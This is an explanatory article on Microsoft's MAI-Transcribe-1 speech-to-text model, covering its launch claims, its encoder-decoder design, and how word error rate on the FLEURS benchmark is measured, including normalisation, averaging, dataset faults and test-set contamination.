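# MAI-Transcribe-1: speech recognition accuracy, speed and cost results

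## What MAI-Transcribe-1 is and how it turns audio into text

MAI-Transcribe-1 is a speech-to-text model, which turns recordings of people talking into written transcripts. Microsoft released it on April 2, 2026, together with a speech generator (MAI-Voice-1) and an image generator (MAI-Image-2). It handles the 25 languages used most in Microsoft's products.

Microsoft AI's superintelligence team built MAI-Transcribe-1. Microsoft AI is the division under Mustafa Suleyman that builds the company's own models. Microsoft set up the team in October 2025, after renegotiating a contract with OpenAI that had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. Suleyman told VentureBeat that ten people built the audio model, and he credited most of its speed, efficiency and accuracy to the architecture and the training data. Microsoft's model catalogue lists the version as 2026-01-23.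 If that is the day they finished, it was less than four months after the team was founded.

Developers could use the model through Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for renting AI models, where it ran as part of the Azure Speech service. Anyone could also try it in a browser on the MAI Playground site. The Foundry release was a "public preview", and Microsoft's developer documentation warns that previews carry no service guarantee and advises against using them for production workloads. Even so, Microsoft AI's launch post, *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026), announced phased rollouts in Microsoft's own products, including Teams and the Voice mode of Copilot, its AI assistant. Moneypenny (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry*, also listed Copilot's new dictation feature.

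The launch claims covered accuracy, speed, computing cost and noise. Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so lower is better. FLEURS is a public benchmark of sentences read aloud in 102 languages. Batch transcription means transcribing a complete recording. *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Suleyman, 2026) compares MAI-Transcribe-1 with Azure Fast, Microsoft's earlier service for fast batch transcription. GPU cost is the cost of the graphics processors that do the transcription, not the price customers pay.

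| | What Microsoft reported at launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Average WER of 3.8% on FLEURS across 25 languages, the lowest of five models | VentureBeat |
| Speed | Batch transcription 2.5 times as fast as Azure Fast | Suleyman |
| GPU cost | About 50% lower than "leading alternatives" | Moneypenny |
| Noise | Reliable with background noise, poor recordings and overlapping speech; three sample clips, no error rate | Microsoft AI |

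### From sound to text

Microsoft disclosed that the model has a bidirectional audio encoder and a transformer-based text decoder, according to VentureBeat's report and The AI Economy's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1 Speech-to-Text Model* (2026). OpenAI's Whisper is the best-known speech recogniser of this type. How these recognisers work is well understood and publicly known, although the details of Microsoft's version are not public.

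A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 of them per second. A single number carries almost no information about which word someone is speaking, so the first step is to turn the list into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. The software takes a short window of audio, typically 25 milliseconds, computes the strength of each frequency within it, then moves forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. It usually groups the frequencies into 80 to 128 bands, which are narrower at the low end, where human hearing distinguishes pitches more finely. Ten seconds of speech become a grid 1,000 columns wide. A vowel appears as a stack of horizontal stripes, and an "s" as a smear near the top. Microsoft has not said that MAI-Transcribe-1 starts from a spectrogram, but nearly all recognisers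 of this type do.

The encoder then reads the grid. Its job is to replace each slice of sound with a list of numbers (a vector) that reflects both the sound itself and its surroundings. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, it does this through an operation called attention. For each position *i* in the recording, the network scores how relevant every other position *j* is. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum:

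h(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j)

Here v(j) is the information from position *j*, a(i, j) is its weight for position *i*, and h(i) is the new vector for position *i*. The encoder repeats this operation through many layers. In a bidirectional encoder, the sum includes every position *j* in the stretch of audio, both before and after *i*. In a causal encoder, the usual alternative, *j* stops at *i*, so no slice can draw on later sound.

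The decoder writes the text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. At each step it takes in the tokens it has already written, consults the encoder's vectors through a second attention operation, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In symbols, the probability of a whole transcript is a product over its tokens:

P(text | audio) = Π P(token t | earlier tokens, encoder output)

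In the simplest scheme, the decoder adds the most probable token to the text at each step and stops when the most probable token is an end-of-text marker. In one of Microsoft's sample clips, a customer in a café asks to change a flight. After "change my", the sound alone might not clearly distinguish "flight" from "fright", especially over the café noise, but the decoder has learned from a great deal of text that "flight" is more likely there. Developers train the network on recordings with known transcripts, adjusting its internal numbers so that the correct tokens get higher probabilities.

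The same knowledge of language can also lead the decoder to write plausible words that nobody spoke, especially over silence or noise. The decoder also adds time because it has to run again for every token, whereas the encoder can process all positions at once.

### Complete recordings and live speech

Reading in both directions helps the model distinguish words that sound alike. "Their flight was late" and "There was a late flight" begin with the same sound, and only the later words show which spelling is right. The decoder produces text from left to right, so it outputs the first word before the second. But the encoder has already processed the second word, so its vector for the first can include that information. Later context also helps when a slamming door drowns out a syllable or a speaker mumbles the start of a name.

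With live speech, the later audio does not exist yet. A bidirectional encoder can wait for more sound, which delays the text, or it can encode what it has and redo the work as more arrives, which takes more computation and may change words already on the screen. Developers who want streaming transcription, where text appears while the person is still talking, therefore tend to use encoders that process only past audio, or at most a fraction of a second of later audio, usually with some loss of accuracy.

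Even when a recording is finished, the encoder may not process all of it at once. Attention compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of the audio quadruples the computation attention requires. Whisper limits this by processing 30 seconds at a time. Microsoft has not said how MAI-Transcribe-1 divides a long file.

Microsoft's advice on live use was inconsistent. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026), the short technical summary that accompanied the release, lists real-time transcription as out of scope but includes live captions among the main uses. The launch post recommends the model for real-time tasks such as dictation and captioning. The model card's instructions for captions partly resolve the contradiction, since they involve cutting the audio into chunks and transcribing each one as it comes. Each chunk is then a small complete recording, and a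 fast enough model can return its text with a tolerable delay. Short chunks deprive the encoder of later context and may cut a word in half, but longer ones make the viewer wait. This is less of a problem for an assistant such as Copilot, which can let the user finish a sentence before transcribing it.

### What Microsoft did not disclose

The fullest public description of the training data is a single sentence in The AI Economy, which describes a diverse mix of human-curated transcripts and machine-transcribed data. Developers commonly use machine-transcribed data because transcribed speech is scarce and expensive, while untranscribed speech is plentiful. They have an existing recogniser transcribe large amounts of audio, then train the new model on the result. This gives the new model far more examples, but it may also learn the old one's mistakes. Microsoft's promotional page *MAI-Transcribe-1*,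 on its Azure AI labs site, attributes the low cost to "architectural optimization" and "representative multilingual corpora" but explains neither phrase.

The model card does not list the number of parameters (the adjustable values that determine a network's size), the number of training hours or a breakdown by language. It also omits the sources of the audio and the name of the recogniser that produced the machine transcripts. Suleyman told VentureBeat that he wanted models with a "clean lineage" of data, but he was describing the company's aims and did not list any sources. Microsoft did not release the model's weights (its trained values), according to LLM Reference's *MAI-Transcribe-1*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of AI models. Outsiders could send the model audio and measure the output, but because they could not inspect the model itself, they cannot check Suleyman's explanation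 that the gains came from its architecture and data.

### Inputs, outputs and missing features

The model accepts WAV, MP3 and FLAC files. The limit at launch was 200 MB per file, and Microsoft's documentation later gave 300 MB. A 200 MB file can hold about an hour and three quarters of uncompressed mono audio at 16,000 samples per second, almost three and a half hours of MP3 audio at 128 kilobits per second, or under 19 minutes of uncompressed CD-quality stereo.

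The model detects the language automatically, but a developer can also force it to use a particular one. It supports 25 languages according to the model card, which lists only 24. The missing one appears to be Norwegian Bokmål, which Microsoft's documentation lists for the model. The sample response in the card contains the length of the audio, one block of text, and an empty list where details of individual phrases would go.

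Three features were missing at launch, and Microsoft promised all of them for later:

- Diarization, which marks who said which words. Without it, the transcript of a meeting is a single run of text with no speakers' names or numbers.
- Context biasing, also called keyword biasing. The developer supplies a list of terms, such as product names or surnames, and the recogniser leans toward them when the sound is ambiguous.
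- Streaming.

According to Microsoft's documentation, MAI-Transcribe-1 doesn't support phrase lists or diarization. The next version, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, adds phrase lists and a setting to choose between a tidied transcript and a verbatim one that keeps every "um", but it also lacks diarization.

### The models Microsoft compared it with

Microsoft bases its accuracy claim on a comparison with four rival models. Whisper-large-v3, which OpenAI released in 2023, has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Whisper was for years the default point of comparison for transcription, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, 1시간분량 오디오를 10초만에 전사하는 60개 언어 음성 인식 모델 MAI-Transcribe-2 출시* (2026), but large-v3 was more than two years old when Microsoft made the comparison. GPT-Transcribe is OpenAI's later, proprietary transcription model.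 Scribe v2 is available through a paid interface from ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in synthetic voices and speech. It supports more than 90 languages, according to Mboizi (2026), in *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Transcribe-2 for Faster, Cheaper Transcription*.

The fourth competing model is from Google, but Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about which one it is. Suleyman's announcement and the model card name Gemini 3.1 Flash. The launch post names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as does The Decoder's caption for Microsoft's chart of results by language. Both are general-purpose models that accept audio among other inputs, but Flash-Lite is smaller and cheaper, and presumably easier to outperform. Microsoft has not clarified which model it used, but Flash-Lite is more likely because the launch post presents the detailed results.

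### Status and successors

MAI-Transcribe-1 was short-lived and has most likely been retired. Mboizi reported on September 9, 2026 that Microsoft had deprecated it toward the end of August, while continuing to support version 1.5. Deprecation normally means that a vendor discourages new use and plans to switch the model off. LLM Reference gives a retirement date of September 15, 2026, when the service would stop answering requests. Microsoft's own undated catalogue entry lists the model as "Preview". The two outside reports are consistent, since retirement usually follows deprecation by some weeks, and the catalogue entry may be older than both. If the model has been retired, nobody outside Microsoft can now repeat the launch measurements or run new ones.

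Four successors appeared within the year. Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-1.5 on June 2, 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026). MAI-Transcribe-2 followed on September 3, according to PyTorchKR, and MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming on October 1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026). The newest, MAI-Transcribe-2.5, entered public preview on December 3 alongside Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026).

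## How word error rate on FLEURS is measured

Microsoft's main accuracy figure for MAI-Transcribe-1 is an average word error rate of 3.8% on FLEURS, calculated from thousands of recordings in 25 languages. To get such a figure, a tester puts each transcript and its reference in the same format, counts the differences, averages over the recordings in each language, and then averages over the languages. Each step involves choices, some of which can change the result by more than the gap between competing models.

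### Counting the errors

The formula is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I count the substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N counts the words in the reference, the transcript that the tester treats as correct. Suppose the reference is "the storm closed the small island airport for two days" and the model outputs "the storm clothes the island airport for the two days". Both have ten words, but comparing them position by position would give five errors, because the loss of "small" shifts the next few words by one place. Scoring software instead looks for the alignment with the fewest errors:

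| Reference | the | storm | closed | the | small | island | airport | for | – | two | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | the | storm | clothes | the | – | island | airport | for | the | two | days |
| Error | | | S | | D | | | | I | | |

That is one error of each type, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%.

To find the best alignment, the software works up from shorter pieces. Let E(i, j) be the smallest number of errors between the first *i* words of the reference and the first *j* words of the output. Then

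E(i, j) = min{ E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1, E(i−1, j−1) + c }

The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a pairing of the two latest words, where c is 0 if the words match and 1 if they don't. The value for the two complete sentences is S + D + I. All errors count equally, so omitting "small" adds as much to the total as omitting "not".

The rate can exceed 100% because N counts only the words in the reference, while the output can contain any number of extra ones. If a speaker says "yes" and the output is "yes yes yes yes", the three insertions divided by one reference word give 300%. This tends to happen when a decoder gets stuck repeating a phrase, a cause that *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) also mentions. OpenAI's original Whisper paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), reports error rates between 102% and 108% for six versions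 of the model on the Assamese part of FLEURS. So WER is not quite the percentage of words a model gets wrong, and subtracting it from 100 does not give an accuracy.

### Text normalisation

Without text normalisation, a capital letter or a comma could make a correctly recognised word count as an error. But testers disagree about how much to normalise. For example, if the reference is "The 25 theatres aren't open." and the output is "The twenty-five theaters are not open.", the number of errors depends on whether normalisation covers numbers, spelling variants and contractions.

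| Rules | Reference becomes | Output becomes | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-case everything and replace punctuation with spaces | the 25 theatres aren t open | the twenty five theaters are not open | 5/6 = 83% |
| Also write numbers as digits, expand contractions and use American spelling | the 25 theaters are not open | the 25 theaters are not open | 0/6 = 0% |

OpenAI published two normalisers with Whisper, one for English and a basic one for other languages, and many researchers have adopted them. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that only the English one converts numbers, contractions and spellings. A formatting difference that is ignored in English can therefore count as an error in Polish or French.

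The English rules also fail in some cases. In one of Kacprzak and Fraś's examples, the reference is "It's twelve twenty-five." and the output is "It's 12:25." The normaliser turns the first into "it is 1225" and the second into "it is 12 25", which counts as two errors against a three-word reference. In a more extreme case, it merges a spoken list of five numbers into 3002 in the reference but keeps them separate in the output, giving a WER of 500%.

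Kacprzak and Fraś measured the effect on real data by comparing pairs of correct transcripts of the same speeches, one with numbers written as words and the other as digits. The WER between them was about 1% for English speeches in the European Parliament and 2.2% for a set of Polish parliamentary speeches. A flawless recogniser could therefore have a WER of 2.2% on the Polish set just because it wrote numbers as digits.

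The choice can also reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper-large-v3 on the English speeches with and without a prompt that made it spell out numbers. Against references with spelled-out numbers, the prompted version had a slightly lower error rate, 8.38% compared with 8.46%. After they normalised the numbers in both the references and the transcripts, it had a higher one, 8.36% compared with 7.87%. They did not test FLEURS, but its sentences come from Wikipedia, where dates and quantities are common, so it probably has the same problem.

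A spelled-out number also has more words in some languages than in others. The year 1984 is one word in German, three in English and six in French, so a model that misses it completely makes one error in German and six in French.

#### Vowel signs and scripts

In several Asian scripts, normalisation can damage words. Whisper's basic normaliser replaces every character in the Unicode category "mark" with a space, and in Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam that category includes the signs for most vowels. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) shows the normaliser splitting उदाहरण, the Hindi word for "example", into उद and हरण.

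This lowers the error rate for two reasons. Mistakes in the deleted vowels disappear, and each word breaks into several fragments, so N grows and one wrong fragment no longer spoils a whole word. Manohar and colleagues scored the small version of Whisper on FLEURS with and without the normaliser:

| Language | Raw WER | Reduction from normalising, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.9% | 21.9 |
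| Tamil | 93.3% | 41.5 |
| Malayalam | 287.4% | 152.2 |

The reductions for English and Finnish were only 5.1 and 3.2 points. Part of the Indian reductions is legitimate, since raw scores also count punctuation differences as errors, but punctuation can't explain why they are so much larger than the English and Finnish ones. The effect persisted in better versions of Whisper, which developers had trained further on each language, with reductions of 10.7 points in Hindi and 34.1 in Malayalam.

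The opposite problem arises when a model outputs the right words in the wrong script, because the scoring software counts every such word as an error. The first recognisers tested on FLEURS did this. *FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that 82.9% of characters were wrong in Urdu. Urdu sounds much like Hindi, and the model had written many of the Urdu sentences in the Hindi script.

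In *SN-WER*, Pattnayak (2026) measured how much of the error is due to script by converting the reference and the model's transcript to the same script before scoring. Whisper's WER on the Odia part of FLEURS fell from 113% to 102%. Across five Indian languages, Whisper-large-v3's WER fell from 70% to 64%, so most of the errors remained. The ranking of the three models Pattnayak tested did not change.

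Microsoft dealt with the same problem by excluding Serbian from the FLEURS average for MAI-Transcribe-2.5, because people write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and models differed in which script they used. That choice is reasonable, but it shows that the tester decides which languages the average covers. Microsoft's benchmark notes for that model do not name the normaliser, although normalisation details take little space. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a study of Russian speech recognition, gives them in one sentence that covers the Unicode form, letter case, punctuation, the treatment of the letter *yo*, and the fact that numbers stay as they are.

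### Counting characters instead of words

WER depends on where words begin and end, but Chinese, Japanese and Thai are not normally written with spaces between words. If the software splits text at spaces, a whole Chinese sentence counts as one word, and one wrong character makes that whole word wrong. Character error rate (CER) uses the same formula as WER but counts characters instead of words. For example, 我们明天去北京 ("we are going to Beijing tomorrow") has seven characters. If a model outputs 门 for 们, the WER is 1/1, or 100%, while the CER is 1/7, or 14%.

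Programs can divide the text into words, but they disagree about where compounds end, and a recognition error can change how they divide the words around it. Counting characters avoids both problems. Korean does use spaces, but people place them inconsistently. Conneau and colleagues cite irregular spacing in Japanese and Korean as a reason for supplying FLEURS transcripts already split into characters, and they used CER for all 102 languages.

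Later users of FLEURS have often returned to WER for languages that put spaces between words. Manohar and colleagues used it for English, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, but left Thai out of that comparison because OpenAI had reported CER for languages without spaces between words. Whisper's basic normaliser can put a space between every character in languages such as Chinese, as Kacprzak and Fraś note, so a figure labelled "WER" may be a CER.

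Character error rate (CER) is usually lower than word error rate (WER) for transcripts of the same quality. If a model outputs "storms" for "storm", it gets the whole word wrong but adds only one character to the correct five. An average that includes both measures therefore mixes different units. This matters little when a tester scores every model the same way, but it is risky to compare languages within the average or to compare averages from different testers. Microsoft's December notes use the term "word error rate" for all 64 languages and do not mention characters.

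### From single recordings to one average

Once every recording has an error count, there are two common ways to get a figure for the language. Pooling adds up all the errors and divides by all the words. The per-example mean first works out a rate for each recording and then averages the rates. With E(k) errors and N(k) words in recording *k*, and K recordings in all:

Pooled WER = Σ E(k) / Σ N(k)

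Per-example WER = (1/K) · Σ [E(k) / N(k)]

Pooling gives every word equal weight, and the per-example mean gives every recording equal weight. Here are two invented models on three recordings:

| | Errors, model A | Rate, model A | Errors, model B | Rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 (40 words) | 2 | 5% | 6 | 15% |
| Recording 2 (25 words) | 1 | 4% | 1 | 4% |
| Recording 3 (5 words) | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
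| **Pooled** | 6/70 | **8.6%** | 7/70 | **10.0%** |
| **Per-example mean** | | **23.0%** | | **6.3%** |

Model A beats model B when the tester pools the words, but loses by a wide margin when the tester averages the recordings' error rates. The example is deliberately extreme. FLEURS consists of full sentences with few very short recordings, so the two methods should normally give much closer results on it.

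The pooled WER and the per-example mean can still differ when a decoder gets stuck in a loop. In a test set of 800 recordings and 16,000 words, about the size of FLEURS in one language, a model might add 200 unwanted words to a single ten-word recording. The pooled WER would then rise by 200/16,000, or 1.25 percentage points. The WER for that recording would rise by 2,000 points, which would add 2,000/800, or 2.5 points, to the per-example mean. Either increase can be larger than the difference between two good models.

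In December, Microsoft specified the per-example mean on the test portion of FLEURS in its notes for MAI-Transcribe-2.5, whereas *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* used pooling. Microsoft's statement covers the newer model, so it does not settle how Microsoft calculated the 3.8% for MAI-Transcribe-1 in April. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026), published in September, specifies the test portion and automatic language detection but not the averaging method. Automatic detection makes the test harder, since a model that picks the wrong language is likely to get nearly the whole recording wrong.

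The last step is to combine the WERs for each language, usually in a simple average. Every language counts equally, regardless of how many people speak it or how many words its recordings contain, so one weak language can have a large effect. If a model had a WER of 3% in 24 languages and 23% in a 25th, its average would be 3.8%, the same as if it had 3.8% in all 25. For the same reason, averages over different lists of languages are not comparable. Microsoft's average for MAI-Transcribe-2.5 is 4.5% over 64 languages, but this doesn't mean it is less accurate than MAI-Transcribe-1, because the longer list may contain harder languages.

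### How FLEURS was made

FLEURS takes its text from FLoRes-101, a machine translation benchmark of 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia that professional translators put into 101 other languages. The test portion of FLoRes-101 was not public, so Conneau and colleagues used the remaining 2,009 sentences, splitting them into 1,509 for training, 150 for development and 350 for testing.

Conneau and colleagues then asked three native speakers of each language to read every sentence aloud, aiming for at least 30% of each sex where possible. Other workers discarded recordings that did not match their sentences, so a sentence could have zero to three recordings. In the first version, about 21.5% of the sentences had none. The recordings are at most 30 seconds long and keep their original background noise. The people who read the test sentences do not appear in the training or development recordings.

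The whole set contains about 1,400 hours of speech, of which 283 hours are for testing, an average of 2.8 hours per language. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public ranking of speech recognisers, lists between 2.0 and 3.5 hours for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. With 350 sentences and three readers, a language could have up to 1,050 test recordings, but discarded recordings reduce that number. *Error-Aware TF-IDF Retrieval-Augmented Generation for ASR Error Correction* (2026) reports 873 recordings in the Persian test set.

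FLEURS makes it easier to compare languages because they share the same content. Sentence 200 in Finnish is a translation of sentence 200 in Turkish, so a high error rate in one language cannot be due to harder topics. Among the collections that Conneau and colleagues compared with FLEURS, only CMU Wilderness, a set of religious readings in 700 languages, has shared content in more languages.

The test set for each language is small. Conneau and colleagues count 1.64 million tokens in the test transcripts, about 16,000 per language, and in most languages a token is roughly a word. At a WER of 4%, a model makes about 640 errors. If the errors were independent, chance alone would move that count by about 50 in either direction, or 0.3 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because errors cluster in difficult sentences and among particular speakers, and each sentence has up to three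 recordings. Comparing two models on the same recordings removes some of this noise, but a lead of 0.1 points in one language is a difference of about 16 errors, which is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Read speech

Unlike people in a meeting, people reading a sentence from a screen rarely interrupt each other, change their minds halfway through or leave a sentence unfinished. The language is different too. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, a Google audit of three public speech collections, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to judge samples and found that formal, literary and encyclopedic sentences dominated FLEURS.

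Models usually do worse on spontaneous speech than on read speech. In the ranking by Srivastav and colleagues, the multilingual test uses only read speech, including FLEURS, while the test on long English recordings uses interviews, company earnings calls and talks. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, which Microsoft compared with its own model, had an average WER of 2.67% on the multilingual test and 7.32% on the long English recordings. Whisper-large-v3 went from 4.81% to 11.2%. The tests also differ in language and recording length, so speaking style explains only part of the gap. But the increase is more surprising because English is usually among a recogniser's best languages.

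Reading aloud can also make recordings harder to transcribe, especially in languages that people seldom read. *Cross-lingual Matryoshka Representation Learning across Speech and Text* (2026) compared the FLEURS recordings in Wolof, a West African language, with spontaneous Wolof speech. The readers were much quieter, hesitated often and spoke less than half as fast, at 7.5 characters per second against 16.9. Hesitations do not appear in the reference, so a model that transcribes them gets extra errors unless the normaliser removes them.

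Foreign names are another difficulty, because translated Wikipedia text contains many of them. *FLEURS-Kobani* (2026), which recorded the FLEURS sentences in Northern Kurdish, found that readers pronounced foreign names and abbreviations inconsistently, and it did not insist on one correct reading. It rated 34.5% of its 7,897 recordings as low quality, mostly because of technical faults such as cut-off words and very low volume. That figure applies only to the Kurdish extension, not to the original 102 languages, but it suggests how common faults can be when volunteers or paid readers record themselves.

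### Errors in the reference transcripts

In FLEURS, the reference transcript is the sentence that the reader was asked to say, whereas in most speech collections someone listens to the audio and transcribes it. If a reader skipped a word and the person checking the recording missed it, a model that transcribes the audio perfectly is still scored as making an error.

The audit by Lau and colleagues found more systematic problems, several of them in widely spoken languages:

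- Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. FLEURS labels its Norwegian as Bokmål, but only 72.7% of the 3,687 sentences were clearly Bokmål. Another 8.8% were Nynorsk and 9.3% mixed the two. In one example sentence, four of eight words differ between the standards, so a model that recognised every word but used the other standard would have a WER of 50%.
- None of the sentences labelled Cantonese are in written Cantonese. About 90% are in Standard Written Chinese, which is based largely on Mandarin, and the rest had no features that identified them as either.
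- Less than half of the Danish audio contained detectable speech. Lau and colleagues inspected it and found speakers too far from the microphone, with the training portion as their example.

The Norwegian problem affects MAI-Transcribe-1 because Norwegian Bokmål is one of its 25 languages. A model that always outputs correct Bokmål cannot reach a WER near zero on the Norwegian test. Every model is scored against the same references, so the ranking may still be correct, but the Norwegian WER will overstate how often a good model misrecognises a word.

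FLEURS also contains silent recordings, which *Fleurs-SLU* (2025) removed before building a test of language understanding from the same data. A silent recording in the test portion would penalise every model, because the correct output is an empty transcript, which counts as deleting every word in the reference and gives a WER of 100%. In a set of 800 recordings, each silent one adds 0.125 points to the per-example mean.

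It is harder to say how many words are wrong in the FLEURS references overall, but a recent estimate exists for VoxPopuli, the collection of European Parliament speeches that Kacprzak and Fraś also used. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) ran four recognisers on VoxPopuli's English test recordings and flagged every word where all four agreed on something different from the reference. The flagged words made up about 3% of all reference words and appeared in 40% of the recordings. Human annotators had also marked 93% of the flagged differences as errors. The FLEURS workers checked each recording against its sentence, so the FLEURS references may well be cleaner. But if even 1% of their words were wrong, that would account for a quarter of a 4% WER.

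### A public test set

Anyone can download the FLEURS test recordings and transcripts, so a developer could include them in a model's training data, on purpose or by accident. The model would then score better on FLEURS than on comparable new speech. This happens with public test sets. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes a published Swiss German model whose documentation lists a 13-hour test set among the data used for training and evaluation.

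Recognisers can also have seen test sentences as text, without the audio, because many now include a language model trained on large amounts of web text. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, for sentences from two speech benchmarks. They found nearly two-thirds of the audiobook sentences in LibriSpeech and nearly a third of the sentences in the English part of Common Voice, many of which come from Wikipedia. The English sentences in FLEURS also come from Wikipedia, so some have probably leaked the same way. Their translations were never on Wikipedia, but they have been public as part of FLoRes-101.

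Leaked text appears to have little effect on WER. Tseng and colleagues trained language models with and without LibriSpeech's books and built speech recognisers on top of them. The recognisers with leaked text assigned higher probabilities to the leaked sentences, but their WER on those sentences fell only from 3.94% to 3.50% in one test set and rose from 6.85% to 6.97% in another.

Learning a benchmark's transcription quirks from its audio seems more serious. Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open models on recordings where the reference was wrong. For example, a speaker in the European Parliament might say "Thank you Mr. President" while the official transcript has only "Mr. President". A model that transcribes the sound should include the thanks. The models with the best scores often reproduced the faulty reference instead, which can give a model a lower WER than a perfect transcriber would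 get. Some also filled in numbers that the researchers had silenced in the audio. The behaviour often weakened with new speakers from the same parliament, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise the benchmark's recordings.

Lebryk and colleagues studied VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech, not FLEURS, and did not test MAI-Transcribe-1. FLEURS has the features that make this possible, though: a fixed transcript style, recognisable recording conditions, and a public training portion that developers may legitimately use. That portion shares no sentences or readers with the test set, but a model trained on it could still learn the transcription conventions, which would put rivals trained without it at a disadvantage.

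Srivastav and colleagues, who organise the Open ASR Leaderboard, acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that a model has never been trained on a test set. As precautions, they use several datasets, so that an unusually good score on one stands out, and include in each ranking at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use. FLEURS's licence allows commercial use, so it would not stop a company from training on the dataset. More recently, Hugging Face announced private test sets that developers cannot download in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, although the default average still uses only the public ones. Microsoft's FLEURS average lacks these safeguards because it relies on one public dataset, and the company has not disclosed which recordings it used to train MAI-Transcribe-1.

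## Accuracy in the 25 languages

When Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-1, its average word error rate on FLEURS was 3.8%, according to VentureBeat and The AI Economy. That is about one error in every 26 words of encyclopedic text read aloud. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5*, a later page on the Azure AI labs site, gives the earlier model's rate as 3.9% and version 1.5's as 3.7%.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same model should produce nearly the same transcripts from the same recordings. The true average may be close to 3.85%, where a tiny change would alter the rounded figure. Microsoft may also have changed its text normalisation, or the model itself, after April. The discrepancy is small, but so is the improvement in version 1.5, which is 0.2 or 0.1 points depending on which starting figure is used.

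Microsoft published the error rates for each language as a chart image, and neither its launch posts nor the news coverage repeats the numbers in text. Both do give counts of the languages in which the model beat each rival, and readers can infer quite a lot from them.

### Which languages they are

Microsoft picked the 25 languages that people use most in its products, according to Suleyman. The April model card names only 24. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026), published in June, lists all 25 that the first model covered, including the missing one, Norwegian Bokmål.

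- **Europe (16):** Czech, Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Norwegian Bokmål, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Swedish.
- **Asia and the Middle East (9):** Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese.

The list is based on product use rather than number of speakers, so it includes Danish, Finnish and Norwegian, with around five or six million speakers each, but not Bengali, with well over 200 million. European languages make up 64% of the average. Most of them have plenty of transcribed speech for training, which probably keeps the average error rate low for any modern recogniser.

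FLEURS also has known faults in two of the languages: mixed written standards in Norwegian and faint recordings in Danish. The rates for Chinese, Japanese and Thai are probably character error rates, though Microsoft has not said so.

### Wins and losses against each rival

VentureBeat reported in how many of the 25 languages MAI-Transcribe-1 beat each of the four rivals. If there were no ties, it lost to that rival in the rest.

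| Rival | MAI-Transcribe-1 had the lower error rate | The rival had the lower error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini | 22 | 3 |
| Scribe v2 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-Transcribe | 15 | 10 |

Suleyman wrote in a footnote to the announcement that MAI-Transcribe-1 ranked first in 11 of the 25 languages. In the other 14, it beat Whisper in all of them and Gemini in 11. It therefore beat Gemini in 22 languages and Whisper in all 25, which matches VentureBeat's counts.

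MAI-Transcribe-1 came first in 11 of the 25 languages, which is less than half, so The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 runs 2.5x faster than its predecessor* is wrong to state, in a caption to Microsoft's chart, that the model leads in most of them. It did have more first places than any other model, because no rival beat it in more than 10 languages.

The counts also show how far its losses overlapped. Let *x* be the number of languages in which Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe both beat it. Each won 10, so at least one of them won in 10 + 10 − *x* = 20 − *x* languages. Altogether the model lost to some rival in 14 languages, and Gemini's three wins can account for at most three of those. So 20 − *x* must lie between 11 and 14, and *x* between 6 and 9:

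| Both Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe won | Exactly one of them won | Only Gemini won | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |

If the chart contained ties and Microsoft counted only outright first places, the same sums apply to languages where a rival matched or beat the model.

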